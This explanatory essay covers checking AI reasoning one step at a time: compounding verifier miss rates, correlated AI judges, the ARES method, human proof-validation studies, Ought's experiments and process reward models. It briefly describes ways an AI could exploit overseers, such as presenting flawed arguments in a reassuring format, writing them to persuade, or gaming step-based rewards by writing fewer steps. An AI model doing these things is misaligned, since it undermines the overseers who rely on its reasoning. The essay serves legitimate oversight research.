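Ought asks how anyone can be confident in an answer if checking it directly gives a low probability and checking it step by step gives a lower one. Part of the solution is that each piece of a split argument should be more certain than the whole. If a step has a 90% chance of being correct, its two halves should have conditional probabilities that multiply to 0.9, such as 0.95 and 0.947. A checker that gives every obvious step 0.95, regardless of its size, will give the same argument a 60% chance if it is split into ten steps. For a 200-step chain to have a 95% chance of being correct, the average step needs a probability of about 0.9997. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence after one reading, but repeated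 checks might justify it.

### How many errors slip through

A simple formula shows how quickly small miss rates add up. Suppose a share e of the model's steps are wrong, the checker misses a share m of those, and the model successfully repairs every error the checker flags. The chance that a given step is wrong and slips through is em. If the steps are independent, the chance that none slips through a chain of n steps is:

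(1 − em)ⁿ

With e = 2%, m = 20% and n = 200, the model makes four mistakes on average and the checker catches 3.2 of them. Without a checker, the chance that a chain contains no mistakes would be under 2%. With the checker, the chance that no mistake slips through is about 45%, so more than half of the accepted chains still contain a bad step.

With this checker, a chain can have at most 12 steps and still reach 95%. For a 200-step chain to reach 95%, the checker could miss no more than about 1.3% of errors. The 20% miss rate is only an illustration. People's miss rates vary with the task, and the effective rate is much higher if the overseer reads only a sample of the steps.

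If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently and either can reject a step, only 4% of errors get past both, and the chance of a chain with no errors rises to about 85%. A third such checker would raise it to about 97%.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose each checker also rejects 5% of correct steps. One checker then raises about ten false alarms over the 200 steps while catching about three real errors, so three out of four objections are mistaken. A chain with no errors at all would have only about a 1 in 28,500 chance of passing without an objection. Adding checkers makes this better or worse depending on who can reject a step:

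| Arrangement | Errors missed | False alarms in 196 correct steps | Chance that no error slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 9.8 | 45% |
| Two, either can reject | 4% | 19.1 | 85% |
| Two, both must reject | 36% | 0.5 | 24% |
| Three, majority decides | 10.4% | 1.4 | 66% |

False alarms waste time and can also introduce errors, because when the overseer rejects a correct step, the model may replace it with a wrong one. If every rejection leads to a fresh attempt with the same 2% error rate, the single checker's 45% falls to about 42%. I worry more about an overseer who has learned that most objections are mistaken and starts to dismiss them.

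A majority vote among three checkers is attractive if checkers are cheap. When a lot depends on the conclusion, it seems better to use two checkers and let either one reject a step, provided someone can resolve about 19 false alarms.

### Checkers who make the same mistakes

The 85% figure assumes that checkers make mistakes independently, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose every checker misses the same 10% of wrong steps, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each checker still misses 20% overall, but two together miss 11%, so the chance of a chain with no wrong steps is 64% instead of 85%. Adding more checkers can't raise that chance above 67%.

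*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which analyzes AI verifiers that check work one after another, calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling. The errors that early verifiers miss are disproportionately the kind that later ones miss too. The problem is likely to be worst when the verifiers come from the same family of models as the system they check.

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Under a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, which is 2.18 for this panel. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be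 equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. At least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers in its data. Taking the majority verdict from repeated calls to randomly chosen judges barely changed the success rate, by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

Choosing judges from different companies may not make them independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examined 18 models from six families and found dependence both within and across families. In a test with three judges, giving less weight to the more dependent ones worked better than a simple majority vote. An overseer might do better still by combining different kinds of checks, such as reading a step and trying numbers in it.

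A single checker's mistakes can also cluster in particular chains. Suppose the checker misses nothing in half of all chains and 40% of errors in the other half. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the chance of a clean chain rises from 45% to 60% because the missed errors are concentrated in fewer chains. In the bad half, the chance is only 20%, and the overseer may not know which half a chain belongs to. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports signs of such clustering when one AI verifier grades a group of answers to the same question, though differences in question difficulty may explain them. Adding verifiers to a vote would not remove this clustering.

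### How ARES handles uncertain premises

If an overseer keeps a yes-or-no list of the steps that later steps can rely on, they must either include or exclude step 12 even when they are unsure about it. ARES, a method by You and colleagues, avoids this choice by going through the chain many times, with step 12 on the list in some runs and not in others.

It needs an entailment model, a program that takes a set of claims and a new claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the set supports the new one. For example, if Sarah has put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk while the sun was setting, the model might return 0.85 for "Sarah is going for an evening run." Each run then works as follows:

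1. Start with the premises, including each with a given probability, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the current set supports the next claim, and record the number.
3. Add the claim to the set with a probability equal to that number, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the chain.

ARES scores a claim by averaging the numbers recorded for it over all runs, and marks the claim as an error if the score is below a threshold. Suppose the premises support claim 1 at 0.8, and claim 2 gets 0.9 when claim 1 is in the set and 0.1 when it isn't. Claim 2 then scores about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Peijnenburg and Atkinson used the same kind of sum against Hume. If claim 2 had no support without claim 1, its score would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

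Repeated runs are necessary because an exact calculation would be hopeless. The last claim of a 50-step chain with 10 premises has 59 claims before it, and each may be in or out of the set, which makes about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets. You and colleagues prove that far fewer runs will do. For a chain of m derived claims, every score will be within ε of its exact value with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of runs N satisfies:

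N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. It implies that the probability of any one score being off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). Summing over m claims, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most 2m·exp(−2Nε²), which is no more than δ when N is as large as the formula requires.

For m = 50, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 381 runs. Doubling the chain to 100 steps raises this only to 415, but halving the permitted error raises it to 1,521. In practice, ARES can reuse outputs when the same set and claim recur, and it needed only 3% to 31% of the samples given by the formula. If the premises are certain and the entailment model outputs only 0 or 1, every run is identical, so one is enough. ARES then follows the overseer's ordinary procedure but continues past the first error.

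The guarantee covers only the sampling. If the entailment model assigns an invalid step a 100% probability of being valid, that step enters the set in all 381 runs.

Confidence in a long chain also depends on how the researchers obtained their probabilities. They had a language model choose from seven phrases and converted "very likely" to 1.0 and "likely" to 0.8, so confidence doesn't fall over a long run of "very likely" steps. If "very likely" had meant 0.99, a 50-step chain in which each claim depended entirely on the one before would have ended at about 0.61. ARES therefore doesn't resolve Hume's worry about length, because it relies on a model that can recognise obvious steps and on a decision to treat them as certain.

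### When ARES beat whole-chain judging, and when it didn't

To test ARES on propagated errors, You and colleagues built a set of artificial problems called ClaimTrees. Each problem supplies rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", and the chain applies them one after another. They removed one rule, which made the step that used it invalid and every later step unsound.

In one example, claim 7 derives SG from AZ using a rule that doesn't exist, and claim 8 correctly applies a real rule to derive C6 from SG. A model that judged the whole chain at once rejected claim 7 but gave claim 8 a score of 1. ARES gave both a score of 0, because SG never entered the set of accepted claims.

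The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The score, macro-F1, balances how well a method recognises sound steps with how well it recognises unsound ones. If there were equal numbers of each, a method that gave every step the same verdict would score about 0.33.

| Steps in chain | ARES | Each step judged given all earlier steps | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
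| 5 | 0.873 | 0.673 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.387 | 0.482 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.340 | 0.385 |

These problems are nearly ideal for ARES, since every chain has an error that spreads and each claim depends on the one before it. But when the researchers inserted a single bad step that no later step relied on, judging the whole chain at once scored a perfect 1.000, and ARES scored 0.965 or 0.994, depending on how it treated the premises.

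On PRMBench, which consists of mathematical solutions and altered versions of them, whole-chain judging and ARES scored about the same with GPT-4o-mini (0.643 and 0.640). With Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model, whole-chain judging scored higher (0.675 versus 0.636). A process reward model trained on mathematics also scored slightly higher on PRMBench by itself (0.749) than as the entailment model inside ARES (0.736). But on ten-step ClaimTrees problems, using it inside ARES raised its score from 0.594 to 0.733.

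With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.708 on DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning chains, while whole-chain judging scored 0.381. Most of that advantage seems to come from judging steps one at a time, because a simpler method that judged each step in turn but trusted all the earlier ones scored 0.699. The researchers note that errors spread less in naturally occurring chains, and that annotators don't always mark the errors that do spread.

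In another test on PRMBench, each method had to pick the correct solution from a pair. Using only the score of the final step, ARES picked correctly 66% of the time and whole-chain judging 25%. Random guessing would get 50%, so ties probably counted as failures. When the researchers averaged the scores of all the steps, ARES got 73%, but the simpler step-by-step method got 79%.

ARES also can't make up for a poor entailment model. Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever claim came next, and with it ARES scored only 0.498 on DeltaBench. The average of its success rates on sound and unsound steps was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

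## How well do people spot a wrong step?

How often people miss a wrong step varies widely. On the same three flawed proofs, one group of first-year students accepted about half, while every mathematician rejected all of them. Most of the measurements come from mathematics education research on proof validation, which means reading an argument to decide whether it proves its theorem. The samples are small and the arguments are rarely longer than ten lines, so the results are a better guide to what people get wrong than to exact rates.

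### Undergraduates and a theorem about multiples of 3

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking a first course in writing proofs. The theorem was that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Each student read four arguments for it, all by earlier students:

- The correct proof supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Its square is then 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, and neither is a multiple of 3.
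- The muddled argument treats odd and even numbers separately, for no good reason, and uses n for two different numbers in the same equation.
- The argument with a gap rewrites n² = 3x as n × n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides n.
- The circular argument supposes that n² is a multiple of 3 and then writes n = 3m, which is what it was supposed to prove.

On first reading, 15 of the 32 judgements were right, eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". The students accepted a third of the flawed arguments outright, and Selden and Selden thought the students would have done about as well by guessing. By the end of the interview, 26 judgements were right. All eight students now accepted the correct proof, but six of the 24 judgements on flawed arguments were still wrong.

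Rereading alone may not explain the improvement. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, never told them whether an argument was right, but she or he answered questions and asked for reasons. One student read the circular argument aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After several questions and 30 seconds of silence, she decided it wasn't, because it had shown something about m and nothing about n.

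The students mostly caught small mistakes, such as a wrong coefficient. They were much worse at noticing that an argument had started in the wrong place. Four of them accepted the circular argument at first, and only two rejected it. One student who accepted it said she "liked it" and could follow it better than the other arguments. The students also said they checked proofs carefully, step by step, so an overseer's own account of how thoroughly they check is probably weak evidence.

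People can be right to reject a proof but have a bad reason for doing so. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of those six had a legitimate mathematical reason. When an overseer rejects a model's step for a bad reason, the model will try to fix the wrong thing.

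### Mathematicians reading the same arguments

Weber gave eight research mathematicians the four arguments, then up to four harder ones. One of the harder arguments, which he wrote as a trap, is a flawed proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relies on the claim that every number with that remainder is divisible by a prime with the same remainder. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

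Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, then gave these five arguments and a sixth from calculus to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. The table shows how many readers accepted each of the five shared arguments. The first column gives the students' final judgements, after the interviewer's questions.

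| Argument | Students (Selden and Selden) | Students (Inglis and Alcock) | Mathematicians (Weber) | Mathematicians (Inglis and Alcock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 8 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Muddled | 3 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Gap | 2 of 8 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| Circular | 1 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Primes | not used | 8 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |

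On the muddled, circular and prime arguments, the Loughborough students accepted 28 of 54, or 52%. The mathematicians in the two studies accepted none of 60. That is impressive, but their true miss rate could still be too high for a long chain. If the judgements were independent, mathematicians who missed 5% of flawed arguments would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The judgements weren't fully independent, because all 20 mathematicians read the same three arguments. Those arguments were also far below the level of the mathematicians' own research.

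The mathematicians were less reliable at recognizing the correct proof, which six of the 20 rejected. The one who rejected it in Weber's study disliked its awkward first three lines, and one at Loughborough complained that the author had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order. Such false alarms are fairly easy for an overseer to deal with, because the model can rewrite the passage.

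All the flawed arguments in the table also reach true conclusions, so trying a few numbers in the theorems would not have exposed the mistakes. The experiments didn't test bad arguments for false conclusions, which worry an overseer more. Those might be easier to catch, because a numerical test of the conclusion could fail, or harder, if a capable model had written them to persuade.

### Supplying the unstated rule

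Written proofs leave out most of the general principles meant to justify moving from one line to another. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a principle a warrant. According to Inglis and Alcock, when a warrant is missing, the reader has to notice that the step needs one, work out what it is, and decide whether it is true.

The argument with a gap shows why stating the warrant is worth the effort. The missing warrant is that if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Since 3 is prime and divides n², it must divide n. A reader who assumes that whatever divides n² also divides n will accept the step too, but that rule is false, because 4 divides 6², which is 36, but doesn't divide 6. The reader has to state the rule to find out that the step depends on 3 being prime.

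All eight of Weber's mathematicians thought of the correct warrant but still disagreed about the argument. Two accepted it, five rejected it, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned. Several reasoned that if the class had already proved the fact about primes, the exercise would be too trivial to set.

This example shows that it isn't enough to ask whether a step follows. The theorem is true, so "n is a multiple of 3" does follow from "n² is a multiple of 3". An overseer who applied that test literally would have to accept the step with the gap, and even the line n = 3m in the circular argument. But each of these steps assumes the whole theorem, so a reader who didn't already know the theorem would have no grounds for accepting them. The overseer therefore also has to ask what justifies each step, and to decide beforehand which theorems the model may use without proof.

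Mathematicians don't always find a rigorous warrant. Weber counted 225 occasions on which one of them read a claim that could be judged. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and couldn't decide on six. In the remaining 77 cases, nearly all in the harder arguments, they were unsure at first and then persuaded themselves that the claim followed:

| How they persuaded themselves | Occasions |
|---|---|
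| A short proof of the step | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

One mathematician had to judge whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but one case is weak evidence for it, because a = 2 also satisfies 3ᵃ + 1 = 5a, which is false for every larger even number.

Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs, or may have been content with high confidence. Being content with high confidence is sensible when reading a colleague's paper, but riskier for an overseer, who will treat the claim as certain from then on.

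### What experts do with their eyes

Inglis and Alcock recorded where their readers looked. The mathematicians and students took about the same time overall (the difference was not statistically significant), so the mathematicians did not do better simply by reading for longer. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more of their time on the words, where most of the logic is.

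The mathematicians also moved between lines more often than the students, 78.8 times per proof compared with 53.3. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. To see whether these were searches for warrants, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of the argument about primes went from a line to the one before it and back. On average, the mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that needed a warrant than for steps that didn't, and the students did it 5.0 more times. Both groups seem to have noticed which steps needed a warrant, but the students put less effort into finding one.

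This is encouraging for stepwise checking, because it suggests that experts already work largely by comparing each line with the one before. Many mathematicians describe their reading differently, and several in Weber's study said that they first skim a proof for its overall structure and then go back for the details. But the mathematicians at Loughborough first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. One of them told the researchers that she usually scans a proof first, but she hadn't scanned this time.

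The proofs may have been too short to need skimming. Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians did attend to structure in another way. Before checking individual lines, they checked which assumptions an argument made and whether these suited the theorem. One rejected the circular argument as soon as he reached n = 3m, because it assumed the conclusion. An overseer checking one step at a time can do the same by comparing each new assumption with the problem's premises.

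### When experts disagree about what counts

At Loughborough, six mathematicians accepted the sixth argument and six rejected it. The argument derives the integral of 1/x from the rule for integrating other powers of x, by letting the power approach −1. One mathematician who rejected it wanted to know how the author was defining the exponential function and the logarithm, since the usual definitions come in a particular order. Another thought it was "probably valid" but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". The last line also relies on the limit of the integrals being equal to the integral of the limit, which needs its own justification.

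Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it then saw an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most of them did not change their minds. They seem to have been applying a different standard rather than overlooking a flaw.

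The disagreement probably doesn't extend to most proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians were divided over one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and largely agreed about typical proofs.

Miss rates and false alarm rates are meaningful only if each step has a right answer. Where experts apply different standards for how much justification a step needs, there is no right answer until somebody chooses a standard, and adding more checkers will only reproduce the disagreement. An organisation that uses many overseers would do better to write down how much justification it expects.

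### Trust in the author

Weber asked the eight mathematicians in his study whether they would check a colleague's proof the same way as a student's, and six said no. Four said they were quicker to assume a dubious claim was wrong when a student had written it. They would try harder to find a correct interpretation of the claim if it were in a colleague's proof.

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes a more direct test. The researchers told nine mathematicians that an argument came from either a mathematician or an undergraduate, and the mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) lists three ways mathematicians read proofs: line by line, module by module, and by relying on the authority of others who have read them.

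Readers save a lot of time by giving a trusted author the benefit of the doubt, and they are usually right to do so. But an overseer who does the same for a model with a good record will start filling gaps in its reasoning instead of reporting them. Overseers would then miss the largest share of errors in the systems whose mistakes are rarest and perhaps hardest to see.

Presentation can have a similar effect. Weber cites a 1989 study by Martin and Harel in which trainee primary school teachers tended to accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and reject valid ones written as paragraphs. A language model can present a flawed argument in whatever format an overseer finds reassuring.

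### Judges who saw one step and nothing else

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested what happens when no reader can see the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the fullest version, several subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step.

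Each judge saw a single step, with its rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others how likely one subclaim was given its quotations. The judges hadn't read the review, and the experimenters tried, not always successfully, to avoid giving anyone two steps from the same argument. Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees, which had 207 steps in their deepest version and about 32 judgements each.

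Ought combined the judgements with a weakest-link rule, under which an argument passes only if every step passes. The rule suits an overseer because one bad step is enough to invalidate a chain. But it doesn't account for how doubts about several steps add up, as they did in Ought's cookie problem.

A step's judges often disagreed, so Ought also needed a way to turn several ratings into one. It chose a percentile of the ratings and a threshold that this percentile had to exceed. For ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The team picked the settings after seeing the data, separately for each type of argument, so as to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. These were the results:

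| | No argument | Quotations only | Subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| True claims rejected | 23 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Calling every claim false would have scored 0.51, so 0.69 is a modest improvement, and fitting the settings to the same 49 trees inflates it. Ought doesn't claim that the deeper arguments did better than the shallower ones, and a four-point gap is weak evidence with so few trees. The experiment does show that people who saw only fragments could tell some good arguments from bad ones. Without an argument, they couldn't tell which claims were true, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 right.

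The best settings for the deepest arguments were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With about 32 ratings per argument, a single judge who rated a step below about 23% could cause the whole argument to be rejected. This is why only one false claim was accepted, and it also explains many of the rejections of true claims.

Judges gave very different ratings to the same step, so the results depended heavily on the choice of percentile and threshold. At the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, nine false claims passed instead of one, and 12 true ones failed. The judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false.

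### Why missing evidence is hard to see

Ought went through the nine false claims that passed at those settings. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that nothing supported some part of the claim. One, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer:

- emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history
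- emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism
- described its politically charged reception
- was excited that it was spreading despite the ban

These together seem to support the claim, but none gives the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was in fact pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

A reader can catch a false statement by comparing it with something known, but to catch a missing statement, the reader must first work out what the step needs, which is the same work as supplying a warrant. Here the warrant would be that anyone who emphasises a film's politics and is glad the film is spreading must be glad that its politics are spreading. That is obviously unreliable once stated, but the judges, like the Loughborough students, may have accepted the step without trying to state the warrant.

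The format made things worse, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation from the review, and a quotation can't show that the review leaves something out. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals to include new claims. Judges also saw quotations without context that would have changed their meaning. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that the reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, but this was hard to show in a 200-character quotation.

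Ought acknowledged other weaknesses in the experiment. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, knowing what the experiment was for, and the instructions changed slightly along the way. The task also differs from checking deductions, because a quotation from a film review can make a claim likely but rarely proves it. Some of the disagreement between judges therefore reflects real uncertainty about how strong the evidence was. Ought suggested trying something simpler next, such as arguments about arithmetic.

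### Mistakes in derivations that people wrote

In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined people's solutions to logic puzzles in P-FOLIO, a dataset that researchers use as a model of good reasoning when they grade AI systems. Each step in a solution lists the premises or earlier steps it relies on. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tested whether each one followed from what it cited.

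Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested, 230 failed. When Ansari and Liza repeated the test with all of a puzzle's premises, 191 of the 230 passed, so not all of the failures were errors of reasoning. In those 191 steps, the conclusion followed from the puzzle, but the cited premises were the wrong ones or too few. For example, one step concluded that some German politician had sat in two parliaments but cited only the premise about the parliaments, not the premise that the man was a German politician.

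Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand:

- In 21, the person had reasoned badly. One puzzle says that a Harry Styles song is not all of three things: classical music, something Max listens to, and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it was not from the 12th century. That is true of the real song, but it doesn't follow, because "not all three" leaves open which one is false.
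- In 11, the language model had mistranslated a reasonable step.
- In seven, the dataset's own formal version of a premise was wrong. One premise calls Bob a businessman, but the formal version calls him only a business person, so the step "Bob is a businessman" failed.

The 21 bad inferences are 1.6% of the steps tested. This is only a rough error rate, because the program couldn't test another 209 steps and Ansari and Liza had already discarded many puzzles whose formal versions were faulty. They warn against treating 52.3%, the share of whole derivations that passed every test, as a measure of human accuracy.

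People cross-checked P-FOLIO's derivations before their release and still missed these 21 errors. Nobody reported how many errors they did catch, so the miss rate is unknown, but invalid steps can get past human reviewers even in short puzzles with every premise in view.

The 191 badly cited steps may matter more to an overseer. An overseer who checks each step only against its cited support would reject all of them, while one who searches the whole list of accepted claims would accept them after more work. The best response is usually to ask the model for the missing citation.

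Researchers who test AI systems rarely measure errors like these, because they need a standard to grade against and human judgement is often the best they have. *QEDBench* (2026), for instance, covers proofs by five AI models in ten university subjects and treats experts' verdicts as correct. Such a test can show how often an AI grader disagrees with the experts, but not how often the experts are wrong.

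### Expertise, time and fatigue

Of these three, expertise has the clearest effect, but a person's expertise varies by subject. One of Weber's mathematicians, an analyst, said that in analysis he had a large stock of examples and a good sense of which arguments would work. In a field he didn't know, he said, he would have to check every step logically because he couldn't trust his intuition. Another said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe a published proof. An overseer who is expert in one part of a model's argument may therefore be close to a novice in another.

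Extra time helps only some readers. One of Selden and Selden's students spent 15 minutes on the muddled argument and then accepted it, apart from what he took to be a minor notation error. Four of Weber's eight mathematicians couldn't settle one step of a correct published proof in the time they spent on it, but might have with a few days or a library.

None of these experiments measured fatigue. The interviews lasted about an hour, and the readers at Loughborough could take a break after each proof. Weber's mathematicians spent between five and 20 minutes on the 24 lines of the four arguments about multiples of 3, or roughly 12 to 50 seconds a line. At that pace, checking a chain of 200 equally easy steps would take between 40 minutes and three hours, and checking one of 2,000 steps would take between seven and 28 hours. Three of the four arguments were flawed, whereas someone checking a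 good model might read for hours without meeting a wrong step. None of these studies tested whether readers stay alert under those conditions.

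## How are human judgements of steps used to train models?

Models write far more reasoning than people can read. In the main experiment by Lightman and colleagues, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, or 930,000 in all. If each solution had ten steps and each step took 30 seconds to check, one person would need nearly 40 years of full-time work to check them all. The researchers instead had people judge a much smaller set of steps and trained a process reward model to predict how people would label new ones.

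A process reward model is mainly used to pick the best of many finished solutions or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

### From labelled steps to a score

The solutions first have to come in steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. People labelled the lines, and the researchers then trained a language model to predict the label at the end of each line. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the result as

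pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

where q is the problem, xₜ is step t, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model instead reads the whole solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is right.

Choosing between solutions requires a single score for each. There are two common ways to get one from n step scores:

- Product: S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
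- Minimum: S = min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The product estimates the chance that every step is correct. The minimum is a version of the weakest-link rule that Ought used for its film reviews. They can disagree:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.656 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.80 | 0.776 | 0.80 |

The product ranks B higher because A's four small doubts together lower the score more than B's one larger doubt, while the minimum ranks A higher because none of A's steps is as doubtful as B's last one. The product also penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 10-step solution gets 0.82 and a 40-step solution gets 0.45, while the minimum is 0.98 for both. The choice made little difference to Lightman and colleagues' results. Their model picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

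The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns step scores into a training reward by giving step t a reward of log pₜ, where pₜ is the scorer's probability that the step is correct. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so a model that maximises its total reward also maximises the product. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each extra step lowers the total unless the scorer is certain of it, and a model can therefore raise its reward by writing fewer steps.

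### DeepMind's comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome-based and process-based supervision on grade-school word problems. For the first, they trained a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and for the second, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. They also trained reward models of both kinds and used them to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. People then checked solutions with right answers for flawed reasoning.

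| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

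The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the models trained only on right answers reasoned worse. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. One of these models correctly found that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer, 12.

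The experiment's best-known result is that the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this drop does not measure the effect of having people label steps. The 14.0% came from the best earlier published system, which used a different and much larger model. The 3.4% came from a model that learned from human-written solutions and then from a reward model trained only on final answers. Using a reward model trained on people's step labels instead gave 3.8%.

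The reward model trained on final answers seems to have learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may not hold outside mathematics. Bad steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers, but in other fields bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result.

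Qualified labellers were hard to find. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who had passed. The remaining 17 agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, in solutions mostly to problems that were difficult for the model.

On the right-answer solutions used for the table, two labellers agreed 87% of the time about whether all the reasoning was correct. But most of these solutions were fine, so labellers would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The 3.4% is an average that would be 0.0% if an error counted only when both labellers saw it, and 6.8% if one was enough. The differences between 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% therefore mean very little.

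### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH collection of competition mathematics, and about 80 times as many step labels. Their labellers called a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable in context and contained only easily verified calculations. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative, including correct ones with calculations too big to check. In effect, the labelling rules required steps small enough for an overseer to check.

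The labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

At first, the labelling resembled the overseer's routine. The model generated several next steps, labellers judged them, and the solution continued from a good one. If all the options were bad, labellers could write their own. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. After collecting about 5% of the data, the team dropped this format and instead showed labellers complete solutions, with labelling ending at the first negative step.

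Labellers qualified by agreeing with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

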